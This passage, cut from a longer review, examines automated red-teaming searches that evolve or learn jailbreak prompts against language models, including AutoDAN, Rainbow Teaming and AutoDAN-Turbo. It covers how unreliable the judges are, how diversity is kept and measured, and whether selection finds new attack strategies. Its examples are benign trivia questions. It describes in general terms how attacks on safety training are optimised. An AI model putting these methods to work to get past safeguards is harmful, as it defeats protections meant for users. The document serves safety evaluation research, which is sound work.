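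*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic estimate of judge accuracy. It used 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five attacks, none of them evolutionary, and tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but ranked last after correcting for false successes. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, although optimisation should have raised them.

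"Coin flip" is too harsh a description of judges in general, because people labelled only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an evolutionary archive also consists mainly of flagged replies, so the figure may be a fair guide there. The paper is unclear about how many of the flagged replies people also found harmful. It gives a count of 1,437, which is 22% of the total, but prints the percentage as 78%.

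In other studies, a second scorer supported at least part of the reported success. *REPRO* (2026) describes an evolutionary red-teaming system whose main judge was Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Qwen3 8B and GPT-4 disagreed on 60 cases, and GPT-4 called the attack a success in 54 of them. Switching to GPT-4 would have raised the reported success rate, so leniency in the chosen judge doesn't explain the result, although both judges could be wrong. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that an attack optimised against a judge had a lower success rate under human labels, but the labels still confirmed part of its improvement.

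Judges also do better when success is a definite event. *ASPI* (2026) tested whether AI agents obeyed instructions planted in the material they read. In one condition, the judge agreed with people (κ = 0.87) more than people agreed with each other (0.80). On the vaguer question of how useful the agents' work was, the figures fell to 0.54 and 0.51.

### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can first define what counts as a success. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines harm through written safety policies instead of lists of examples. This makes the intended standard clearer, but a judge still has to apply it correctly.

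Designers can also close loopholes in the score before the search begins, but only the ones they have thought of. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) earns more reward the closer a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, and another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Liu, Kemik and colleagues give no credit when the target returns nothing or the judge's output is unreadable, so that a technical fault can't count as a success.

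A separate final judge makes it harder for a search to exploit one model's quirks. Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments used Llama 2 70B to select the prompts and GPT-4 to measure the results. EvoFlint's results, by contrast, depend on GPT-4o alone.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an attack that samples 392 replies to each request and submits the best one. When they chose the best reply with a separate scorer, trained in the same way as the final judge but on different data, the success rate dropped only modestly. Most of the successes may have been real, or the two models may have made the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges' verdicts were almost unanimous but consistently differed from people's. Averaged scores from several judges didn't clearly match human ratings either.

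Testers can also send the same prompt to the target several times, but whether this helps depends on how they count the results. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and the target gives four harmless replies. A rule that accepts any one flagged reply produces a false success 19% of the time, while a rule that requires three flagged replies lowers this to 0.05%. The stricter rule also discards most real but unreliable attacks, since an attack that works 30% of the time would pass only about 8% of the time. Both false-success rates assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, but if the target makes the same joke in all four replies, a judge that misreads it once will probably misread it every time.

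Human labels on a sample of the flagged replies give an estimate of the judge's precision, which can be used to correct the success rate. If the judge reports success on 80 of 100 requests and people confirm 60% of the flagged replies they check, the corrected rate is 48%. If the judge's errors are independent and its precision is p, the chance that at least one of K flagged replies to a request is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.6, this rises from 60% for one reply to 94% for three. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. But checking only flagged replies does not show how many successes the judge missed.

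Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If people rate 70 of 100 randomly chosen replies as unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. Human raters also follow different rules about what to count. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted harmful instructions even if they wouldn't work, while Wan and colleagues counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The annotator in Wan's study couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

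Using a small sample of human labels to improve the judge also risks overfitting to that sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80% of a 15-item subset. With the same instructions, agreement on the full set of 54 items was 51.9%.

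## How a search is kept from settling on one kind of attack

Even with a perfect judge, a search that selects on one score tends to fill up with versions of one attack. Suppose a population of trivia questions is half geography and half chess. The geography questions fool the target 60% of the time and the chess questions 50%. If questions have offspring in proportion to their success, and the offspring keep their parents' topic and success rate, the ratio of geography to chess questions grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Geography questions make up 86% of the population after 10 generations and 97% after 20, although the chess questions still fool the target half the time.

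Chance has a similar effect. If both topics were equally successful, their shares would drift at random until one disappeared, and only a mutation could bring it back.

Methods that prevent this are called niching, because candidates compete mainly with others like themselves. Shelar and Desell review several, including fitness sharing, which dates from 1987 and lowers the score of candidates in crowded regions. In a simple version, the program divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates. Suppose there are 100 geography questions that each score 60 before the division, and 10 chess questions that each score 50. A geography question then scores 60/100, or 0.6, and a chess question scores 50/10, or 5. Each chess question now has more offspring, and the population settles at 60 geography questions and 50 chess questions, where every question scores 1.

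Every niching method needs a rule for deciding which candidates are alike, and this is hard with text. "Name a city that is a capital" and "Name a city that isn't a capital" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

### Near-copies in a full grid

Rainbow Teaming counts two prompts as different if they have different risk categories or attack styles. But one prompt can fit several labels. "What country does Hawaiian pizza come from?" is about both food and geography, and adding "mate" at the end makes it informal. With small changes, this question could fill all four cells of a grid with two topics and two styles. The grid would then be full of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness.

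Selection tends to produce near-copies, because a light edit of an attack that already works is more likely to win a new cell than an untried idea is. Rainbow Teaming therefore uses a filter that discards a new prompt if its wording is too similar to its parent's. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases the texts in a collection share, and a score near 1 means that they repeat each other heavily. Comparing the archives on success rate alone would therefore favour the more repetitive one.

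The filter can't remove all repetition. It compares a prompt only with its parent, so a grandchild can return to its grandparent's wording. It also compares words rather than meaning, so it could reject a question about the capital of Austria for resembling one about the capital of Australia, yet accept a reworded version of the question about Australia.

### Many prompts in each cell

RainbowPlus, from Dang and colleagues, lets a cell hold more than one prompt. In each iteration, the mutator writes 20 candidates for one cell, a BLEU filter removes those that are too similar, and a safety classifier estimates the probability that each remaining candidate draws an unsafe reply. Every candidate with an estimated probability above 0.6 joins the cell.

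Scoring candidates separately makes large cells practical. Comparing 20 candidates with 100 stored prompts would take 2,000 comparisons, while scoring them takes 20 judgements. However, new prompts no longer replace stored ones, so a prompt that scores 0.61 stays for the rest of the run. The search picks parents from the archive at random. If every stored prompt has the same chance, a family of prompts with many members will produce more offspring, and the archive could become less varied even though nothing is removed from it.

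The threshold was fairly lenient. A run of 1,000 iterations produces at most 20,000 candidates, and on Ministral 8B the archive kept 10,418 of them, or about 104 per cell. Keeping so many prompts lowered the average quality. The full archives for Ministral had success rates of 87% to 89%, compared with 96% to 97% for the best prompt in each cell.

The benefit of the extra prompts is less clear, since Dang and colleagues measured variety only with one prompt per cell. As the paper describes it, the similarity filter compares candidates only within each batch, so two iterations can still add nearly the same prompt to a cell.

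Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with other attacks on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds up a library of attack strategies. Almost all of that lead comes from Llama 2, where RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Without Llama 2, the averages would be 81.3% and 80.9%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, a closed model, RainbowPlus reached 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

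### Species in place of labels

A grid can only keep apart the kinds of attack that its designers have named. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, let the program form the groups itself. Their system, ToxSearch-S, extends the earlier ToxSearch, which bred prompts to get toxic replies and had no separate groups. It measures the distance between two prompts u and v as

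d(u, v) = 0.7 × (distance between the prompts) + 0.3 × (distance between the ratings of the replies)

The first distance compares vectors that represent the prompts' meanings, and the second compares the moderation service's ratings of the replies on eight qualities. Both distances range from 0 to 1.

Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance between them, d, is below 0.25. For instance, if a prompt is 0.2 from the leader in meaning and its reply is 0.1 from the leader's reply, d is 0.17 and the prompt joins. If those distances are 0.4 and 0.3, d is 0.37 and the prompt goes into a reserve pool, where it may later help found a new species. A species holds up to 25 prompts. If a species supplies parents but goes seven generations without improving, the program stops breeding from it.

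In early tests with five runs of each version, the highest toxicity rating was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the prompts covered more topics with species. The paper also gives 1.0 as the highest rating and doesn't explain the difference. A larger comparison by Shelar and Desell (2026), *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, didn't confirm the gain. They ran ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 prompts per run. The median peak rating was lowest for ToxSearch-S and highest for RainbowPlus, although seven runs were too few to establish a difference.

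The same comparison measured the variety of each run's 50 most toxic prompts in two ways. RainbowPlus had the greater average distance between prompts, while ToxSearch-S had more clusters, which are groups of at least three prompts that lie close together. To see how a set can be more spread out yet have fewer clusters, suppose that six trivia questions are placed on a line from 0 to 100 by meaning, and that a cluster needs three questions within 5 units.

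| Positions of the six questions | Average distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 50, 51, 52 | 30.5 | 2 |

The evenly spread questions form no clusters because each is too far from the others. The second set forms two clusters of three near-copies each. Shelar and Desell interpret the clusters in ToxSearch-S as distinct modes of behaviour, and they may be right, but a high cluster count also requires some repetition.

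### Five searches on the same budget

In *Incremental Speciation*, Shelar and Desell tested how much a search's results depend on the way it forms species. They compared all four combinations of two similarity measures and two grouping methods, along with a search without species. Each of the five configurations had ten runs of 2,000 prompts and started from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the prompts and answered them. Fitness was the reply's rating for illicit content from OpenAI's moderation service, lowered for refusals.

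One measure of similarity compared vectors of the prompts, as before, but left out the replies. The other used a model trained to predict whether one text implies another:

d(p, q) = 1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)]

If the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the distance is 0.2. It is close to zero only when each prompt appears to imply the other.

The leader-based grouping method works like the one in the original ToxSearch-S. The density-based method has no leaders. It links prompts that have enough close neighbours, so a species can be a long chain in which each prompt resembles the next. For example, a method that links words differing by one letter would put FOUR, FOUL, FOIL and FAIL in the same species, even though FOUR and FAIL share only their first letter. If FOUR were the leader and members had to be within one letter of it, only FOUL of these could join.

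The table gives medians over the ten runs. The last column is the largest species' share of all prompts that belonged to a species.

| Similarity | Grouping | Fitness of the top 50 | Species | Share in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Implication | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Vectors | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4.0% |
| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7.0% |
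| None | No species | 0.60 | n/a | n/a |

The density-based searches had the highest fitness, but results varied so much between runs that their advantage over the leader-based ones may be due to chance. The estimated difference was 0.050 with vectors (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with implication (−0.004 to 0.315), and both intervals include zero. The paper gives no interval for the larger gap with the search without species, so we can't say how reliable it is.

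The leader-based searches also permanently stopped breeding from prompts that no longer fitted a species, while the density-based searches kept every prompt as a possible parent. Any real advantage of the density-based searches could come from this larger supply of parents.

None of the methods preserved variety among the best prompts. The average distance between the top 50 prompts fell during the search in all five configurations, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed the decline. The ranking probably explains part of this, since a list of the highest-scoring prompts fills up with relatives of whichever attack works best.

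The searches differed more clearly in the topics of their strongest attacks. Among prompts and species scoring from 0.9 to 1, the search with vectors and density had 21 species covering 20 topics. The search with implication and density had 70 prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting prompt. Median fitness was 0.80 in both searches, so it did not reflect this difference.

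### What a count of species measures

The search with two species scored as well as the one with 55, and searches with more species didn't reliably produce more varied top prompts. The number of species is a poor measure of diversity because it depends heavily on how the program draws the boundaries between them.

Before the main experiment, Shelar and Desell applied all four ways of forming species to the same collection of 3,139 prompts. With the settings they later used, they got 10, 167, 356 and 463 species. For the method based on vectors and density, raising the distance at which two prompts count as neighbours from 0.05 to 0.30 reduced the number of species in that same collection from 237 to one.

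A species can also contain more than one kind of attack. On that collection, 80.6% of the prompts grouped into species using implication and density were off-topic for their group, compared with 1.7% using vectors and density. Chains had joined prompts about unrelated subjects. A count of species also leaves out prompts that belong to none, which made up between 32% and 63% of the population at the end of the main experiment.

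Running a search in parallel can change how many species it finds. When Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus, they also ran ToxSearch-S with four parallel workers. The search was about 3.2 times faster and produced significantly more species, but peak toxicity did not reliably increase. The workers returned prompts in a different order, which affected how the program grouped them into species.

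Part of the problem is that a plain count gives a species with one thousand members the same weight as one with two. For topics, Shelar and Desell used an effective number that takes size into account:

N = exp(−[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …])

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are each group's share of the prompts. Two groups of equal size give an effective number of 2, while groups with 99.5% and 0.5% of the prompts give about 1.03. The effective number corrects for unequal sizes, but it still depends on how the program formed the groups.

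### A small grid with mostly empty cells

Mitra returned to a fixed grid but evolved descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description names a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario, and an encoding, which either disguises the text or leaves it plain. Templates turn the description into a prompt. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six bands of prompt length.

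The targets were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral Small 2, an open coding model that Mitra describes as having no dedicated safety training. Each run evolved a population of 30 prompts for 30 generations, or 900 prompts in total, except Devstral's, which stopped after 20. The judge checked replies for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance. The best scores were 1.0 on Devstral, 0.8 on GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and 0.4 on Claude.

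The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Mitra takes this as a sign that the search had covered what it could within its budget. But the strategy, the encoding and one fixed placeholder request probably determine most of a prompt's length, so many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill.

Mitra ran no other method for comparison, so the paper doesn't establish that evolution helped. Six strategies and six encodings make only 36 combinations, so 900 prompts would be enough to try each one 25 times without any selection.

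The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper's algorithm allows scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, but the results and list of settings include 0.8, which the paper never defines separately. In a check of 50 replies, the judge was wrong about 12% of the time, mostly because it counted ambiguous replies as refusals. The placeholder request named no particular harm, so even full compliance might not have produced anything dangerous.

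The results for Claude show how a coarse score can stop a search. All six strategies reached 0.4 but no higher. A new prompt must score higher than the stored one to replace it, so once a cell held a prompt that drew an ambiguous reply, another such prompt could not replace it. Mitra suggests that Claude's tendency to redirect the conversation gives an attacker less to work with than a plain refusal does. A judge with a finer scale might have distinguished among the ambiguous replies.

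### Sampling in proportion to reward

A trained attacker can avoid settling on one attack if its training has a different goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for getting the highest score it can, and one reliable prompt achieves this. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each prompt y with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(y) = R(y) / Z

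Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Suppose only three trivia questions exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Z is then 2, and the attacker should ask each question with a probability equal to its reward divided by Z, which gives 45%, 30% and 25%. An attacker that only maximised reward would always ask the question with the reward of 0.9.

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so a standard GFlowNet has to estimate Z while it trains, which can make the training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing pairs of prompts. If P(y) = R(y)/Z for every prompt, then

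P(y₁) / P(y₂) = R(y₁) / R(y₂)

because Z cancels out. The question worth 0.9 should appear 1.5 times as often as the one worth 0.6, whatever Z is. Training penalises departures from this ratio and ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise.

Kwon and colleagues tested several attackers on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. Each attacker produced 1,024 prompts. A program then grouped the successful prompts by similarity and counted each group as one unique attack.

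| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 91.7% | 3 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained on other models | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO succeeded with more than 900 prompts, which the program sorted into three groups. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded with only about 75, but nearly all of them were different attacks.

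The unique counts depend on the similarity threshold, just as species counts do. The comparison also disadvantages Rainbow Teaming. Its archive holds far fewer than 1,024 prompts, so Kwon and colleagues combined several runs that all filled the same grid of styles and topics.

Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't guarantee variety either. The rule applies to individual texts, so if one trick has 98 wordings and another has two, all equally rewarded, the attacker will use the first trick 98% of the time. Fitness sharing would reduce that imbalance. A GFlowNet can also fail because of a flawed reward, as other searches can. With the safety classifier's score as the only reward, both versions began producing gibberish, which the classifier sometimes rated as mildly toxic, and neither found a successful attack. The 134 unique attacks depended on an added rule that gives no reward to prompts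 containing very improbable words.

### Trading success for variety

Hu and colleagues directly measured how much success an attacker gives up for variety. Their non-evolutionary system, Jailbreak-Zero, has a language model write thousands of prompts from a description of a safety policy and keeps the ones that work. It can then train the model on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts. To encourage variety, the team repeatedly removed one of the two most similar successes from the training data.

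The results below use Llama 3.1 8B as the target and cover 14 safety policies. Topics is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. Realism compares the prompts with real users' messages, and higher is better.

| Version of the attacker | Success rate | Topics | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No training, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
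| Trained on all kinds of successes | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes with near-copies removed | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Near-copies removed, realistic prompts preferred | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing near-copies from the training data then almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. Removing Rainbow Teaming's filter for near-copies raised its success rate by seven points and made its archive far more repetitive. In both cases, filtering increased variety a lot and reduced success by a fairly small amount.

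Hu and colleagues describe their method as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse. Their results show such trade-offs among the trained versions, but the last version in the table beats the untrained attacker on all three measures. An observed trade-off may therefore be a limit of the method that another method could overcome, rather than a fixed limit.

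### What coverage means

Papers on these searches often report coverage but define it differently. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* and Mitra's study, a cell counts as filled even if its prompt failed. Hu and colleagues count a policy as covered only if more than 10% of the attempts produce successful prompts that aren't near-copies of one another. With their budget of 10,000 attempts, an attacker could find 900 different working prompts for a policy, and the policy would still count as uncovered.

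Whichever rule a paper uses, the designers of the search choose the total number of cells. If all 100 cells of a ten-by-ten grid are full, coverage is 100%. Adding an eleventh attack style that nobody has tried creates ten empty cells and lowers coverage to 91%, even though the model and the stored attacks haven't changed. Merging two styles can raise coverage.

Forming species from the texts removes the grid but doesn't supply a better total to measure coverage against. Shelar and Desell labelled topics against their 50 starting prompts, and they state that the resulting coverage depends on those prompts and isn't a full inventory of possible topics. A coverage of 97% therefore means that a search filled 97% of the cells someone chose to include. Nobody knows how many ways a model can fail, so coverage can't measure what share of them the search found.

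## Whether selection finds attacks that nobody specified

An attack found by a search can be new to the search's designers in three ways. Suppose the designers of a trivia search name two topics, geography and food, and two styles, formal and slang. They start the search with formal questions about geography and slang questions about food.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | Another formal question about geography that fools the target |
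| The combination | A slang question about geography |
| The kind of attack | "In which year did Sydney stop being Australia's capital?" |

Sydney has never been the national capital, so the last question rests on a false assumption, and a model that answers with a year has failed. Nothing in the starting questions or the named categories suggests building a question on a false assumption. If the mutator's instructions don't suggest it either, the search has found a kind of attack that nobody specified.

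The trick may still be an old one. People have long asked questions with false assumptions built in, and a language model's training data probably contains thousands of them. A safety team benefits from learning that its model is vulnerable, wherever the trick came from, but if the mutator reproduced it from training data, selection didn't invent it.

Language models also write new sentences even when nothing is selected, so a claim that evolution found a new attack needs a comparison with what the same mutator would have written without selection.

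### AutoDAN with and without its parts

Liu and colleagues built up AutoDAN one component at a time. Their basic version used a genetic algorithm that started from a plain instruction and mutated prompts by swapping synonyms. They then replaced the plain instruction with the human-written role-play prompt and the synonym swaps with rewording by a language model, and added the word-level search. They ran each version on Llama 2 7B chat and also tried the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5.

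| Version | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompt, no search | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Basic genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| With the human-written prompt as the start | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| With language-model mutation as well | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| With word-level search as well | 60.8% | 65.8% |

On Llama 2, the human-written start added 14 percentage points, the language model 15 and the word-level search about five. Each gain depends on which components were already in place, so adding them in another order might have produced different gains.

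The table doesn't show what selection added, because every version of the genetic algorithm selects in the same way. Comparing the last row with the first seems to answer the question, but the human-written prompt got one attempt at each request, while the search could run for 100 rounds with a whole population. Repeated attempts raise the success rate without any evolution. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed at least once in

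1 − 0.977⁴⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61% of cases, which happens to match the full algorithm. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are harder than others and rewordings of one prompt share its faults, so 40 of them would probably achieve less. A fair control would reword the human-written prompt as many times as the search does, score every version and keep the best, without letting any of them become a parent.

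AutoDAN's falling loss curve also doesn't settle whether selection finds attacks that nobody specified, because any program that keeps its best result so far will show steady improvement, even if it guesses at random.

Results from a different test make the 61% look less reliable. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports HarmBench results for many attacks, including the original AutoDAN. On Llama 2 7B chat, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% of requests, while plain requests with no attack succeeded 0.8% of the time. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN reached 66.0%, compared with 39.0% for human-written prompts and 24.3% for plain requests. HarmBench uses different requests and a stricter judge than AutoDAN's keyword check, so these figures don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that the benefit of the search varies greatly with the target and the test.

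AutoDAN finds new wording for one person's role-play prompt. The algorithm cannot distinguish a new idea from a better phrasing of the old one, because both appear only as a higher score.

### Rainbow Teaming without its archive

Samvelyan and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, testing Rainbow Teaming against two reduced versions of itself on Llama 2 7B chat. One version wrote each new prompt from scratch for a risk category, without drawing on the archive, and then applied an attack style. The other took parents from the archive but always aimed the offspring at the parent's own cell. The full method had a higher success rate than either. The paper shows these results only as curves, but it gives numbers for a similar test on trivia questions.

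| Measure | Written from scratch | Reusing earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Cells filled | 90% | 97% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so we can infer from the fitness figures that roughly 77% of the questions written from scratch fooled the target, compared with about 90% of those derived from parent questions. The version that didn't use parent questions left gaps mainly among the short questions.

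Questions descended from earlier ones varied more than fresh questions, although one might expect the opposite. A language model that is given the same request repeatedly probably keeps producing similar answers, and a parent question gives it a different starting point.

Both versions could keep their successes, so the comparison tests the value of reusing earlier questions. However, the full method started with 256 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection, and rewrote their descendants, while the other version generated its candidates without using existing questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the quality of the starting questions.

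The test also can't separate the effect of inheritance from that of selection. A control run could do this by keeping parents and offspring but choosing at random which prompt stays in each cell. If it did nearly as well as the full method, most of the benefit would come from giving the mutator varied texts to rewrite, and the judge's choices during the run would matter little.

The full method beat the version confined to one cell, so moving prompts between cells seems to help, as the idea of stepping stones predicts. A slang attack about one risk, for example, may need only a small change to work for another.

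The search finds working examples of combinations that the designers requested. They named the ten risks and ten styles, and the program assigns the mutator one of the 100 combinations each time, so these results don't show that the search found new combinations.

### Combining tactics collected from people

When the set of ingredients is much larger, nobody can request every combination. *WildTeaming*, an earlier red-teaming project, collected about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, and sampled from them at random to instruct an attacking model. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so almost any combination that works will be one that nobody has tried.

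Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replaced the random choice with a learned one. They used a bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. In each trial it draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed. An attacking model turns the most promising combination into a prompt, and the program updates the network using a judge's verdict on the target's reply.

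The network receives each ingredient as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so one success also raises its estimate for similar ingredients. In a trivia version, a slang question about rivers that fooled the target would make the program more likely to try slang questions about lakes. The estimates also include some deliberate randomness so that the program sometimes tries unfamiliar combinations. Zymet and colleagues tested one version that explored widely and one that concentrated on what had worked. Each version had 10,000 trials against each target, the same number as the random method.

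| Target | Random choice | Learned, exploring widely | Learned, concentrating on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Searches that learned from their results found clearly more working combinations than random choice did with the same number of trials, and learning didn't always narrow the search. On Llama 3 70B, successful attacks from the version that explored widely used 1,321 different requests, compared with 864 for random choice, and were about as varied in meaning. The version that concentrated on successes used 1,052 different requests, but its attacks were more similar to each other.

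This is good evidence that a search can find new combinations, but the method isn't evolutionary, because each trial builds its prompt from the collected ingredients rather than from earlier prompts. The results show that feedback is valuable when a search has trillions of options, but not whether breeding from earlier prompts would use that feedback better or worse.

The experiments also do not demonstrate a new kind of attack. Zymet and colleagues sorted the successful tactics into nine families, including fictional framing, role play and obfuscation. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that these families match the categories already documented for the collection, and concludes that the program exploits known weaknesses more efficiently. But the match was almost certain, because the researchers grouped the tactics used in the prompts and not the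 finished prompts. If the attacking model added its own tactic while writing a prompt, this analysis would have missed it.

On HarmBench, the program also found a working attack for 93.4% of the requests to Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own strategies. Help Net Security points out that the figures for rival methods come from earlier publications, that the program had already trained for 10,000 trials, and that it could make 150 attempts at each request. With 150 independent attempts, a 1.8% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 93%.

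Even so, tactics that people had already written down defeated the target on nearly every request. A high success rate alone is therefore not evidence that a system has discovered new tactics.

### Surprises in artificial evolution

Evolutionary programs have found solutions that their designers thought impossible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such first-hand accounts from researchers. Two involve MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Rainbow Teaming is based on.

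One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they first searched for many different ways to walk. They sorted these into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and MAP-Elites looked for the fastest walk in each cell. The team assumed that one cell would stay empty, since it required all six feet to stay off the ground. The search filled it with a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

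In another case, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box almost as if its gripper still worked.

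In a third case, digital organisms followed a trail of food and lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to go one step too far. But one run produced an organism with a perfect score. It had evolved a way to count its steps and stopped after a fixed number.

The elbow-walking robot is the most relevant example for red-teaming because it shows that searching a fixed grid can produce solutions its designers did not foresee. They had named the cell but did not know how a robot could fill it. Similarly, a cell labelled "formal geography" could contain a trick question that none of the designers had thought of.

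Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories are evidence that surprises happen, but not of how often. Surprise also depends on what the researchers expected. In many of the other cases, the program exploited a badly chosen score, much as a prompt search can exploit its judge. Such exploits are unplanned, but they aren't useful discoveries about the target.

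More importantly, random changes to a robot's controls contain no information about how other robots have walked, so the search had to find elbow-walking by trying variants and keeping the ones that worked. A language model that rewrites prompts, by contrast, has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people trick each other, and probably about how they trick chatbots.

### Strategies without a human list

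AutoDAN-Turbo, a later project with the same lead author as AutoDAN, is meant to work without any human strategies. Liu and colleagues say it discovers strategies "from scratch", with no human intervention and no list to choose from.

At the start, an attacking model tries to get past the target's refusals using any strategy it can generate, and a second model scores the replies. The program then compares pairs of attempts. When one scored higher, a third model names and describes what that attempt did differently and adds the strategy to a library. On later requests, the program looks up strategies that helped after similar replies, and the attacking model reuses or combines them.

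For example, suppose a plain question about Australia's capital scores 2, while a version that mentions a famous professor's opinion scores 6. The method might then add "appeal to an expert" to its library. It resembles a genetic algorithm, though it isn't one, because it keeps high-scoring ideas and uses them in later attempts.

The largest libraries contained 56 or 73 strategies, depending on the attacking model. The best version succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming. It is a strong attacker, but it is hard to tell from the number of strategies how many discoveries it made.

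One reason is that the definition of a strategy covers any added text that leads to a higher score, whether that text is a new idea, a better phrasing or something the scoring model happened to rate highly. The first stage also draws pairs of attempts at random from a log that covers many requests. As the paper describes this step, the two attempts may concern different requests, and one may score higher only because its request was easier. The model that writes the descriptions also classifies strategies as the same or different, so the total depends on how finely it distinguishes them.

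The paper's main example is a strategy that combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Advertisers have used both for generations, and Rainbow Teaming's list of styles already included appeals to authority, so this looks like a new combination of known techniques at most.

Adding human strategies still helped. When Liu and colleagues inserted seven strategies from published papers, with Llama 3 70B as the attacking model, success rose from 88.5% to 93.4% on a version of GPT-4 and from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama 2 7B chat. Inserting them at a different point in the run raised both rates by only about two points. The gain for a smaller attacking model is hard to interpret because its starting rate on GPT-4 is 83.8% in one table and 73.8% in another. People evidently had some useful ideas that the library lacked, as one would expect if the system had explored only part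 of what was possible.

Later systems such as TreeTeaming and EvoFlint also build and revise whole strategies. They need fewer human-defined categories than Rainbow Teaming, but a language model still proposes each new strategy.

### Invention or memory

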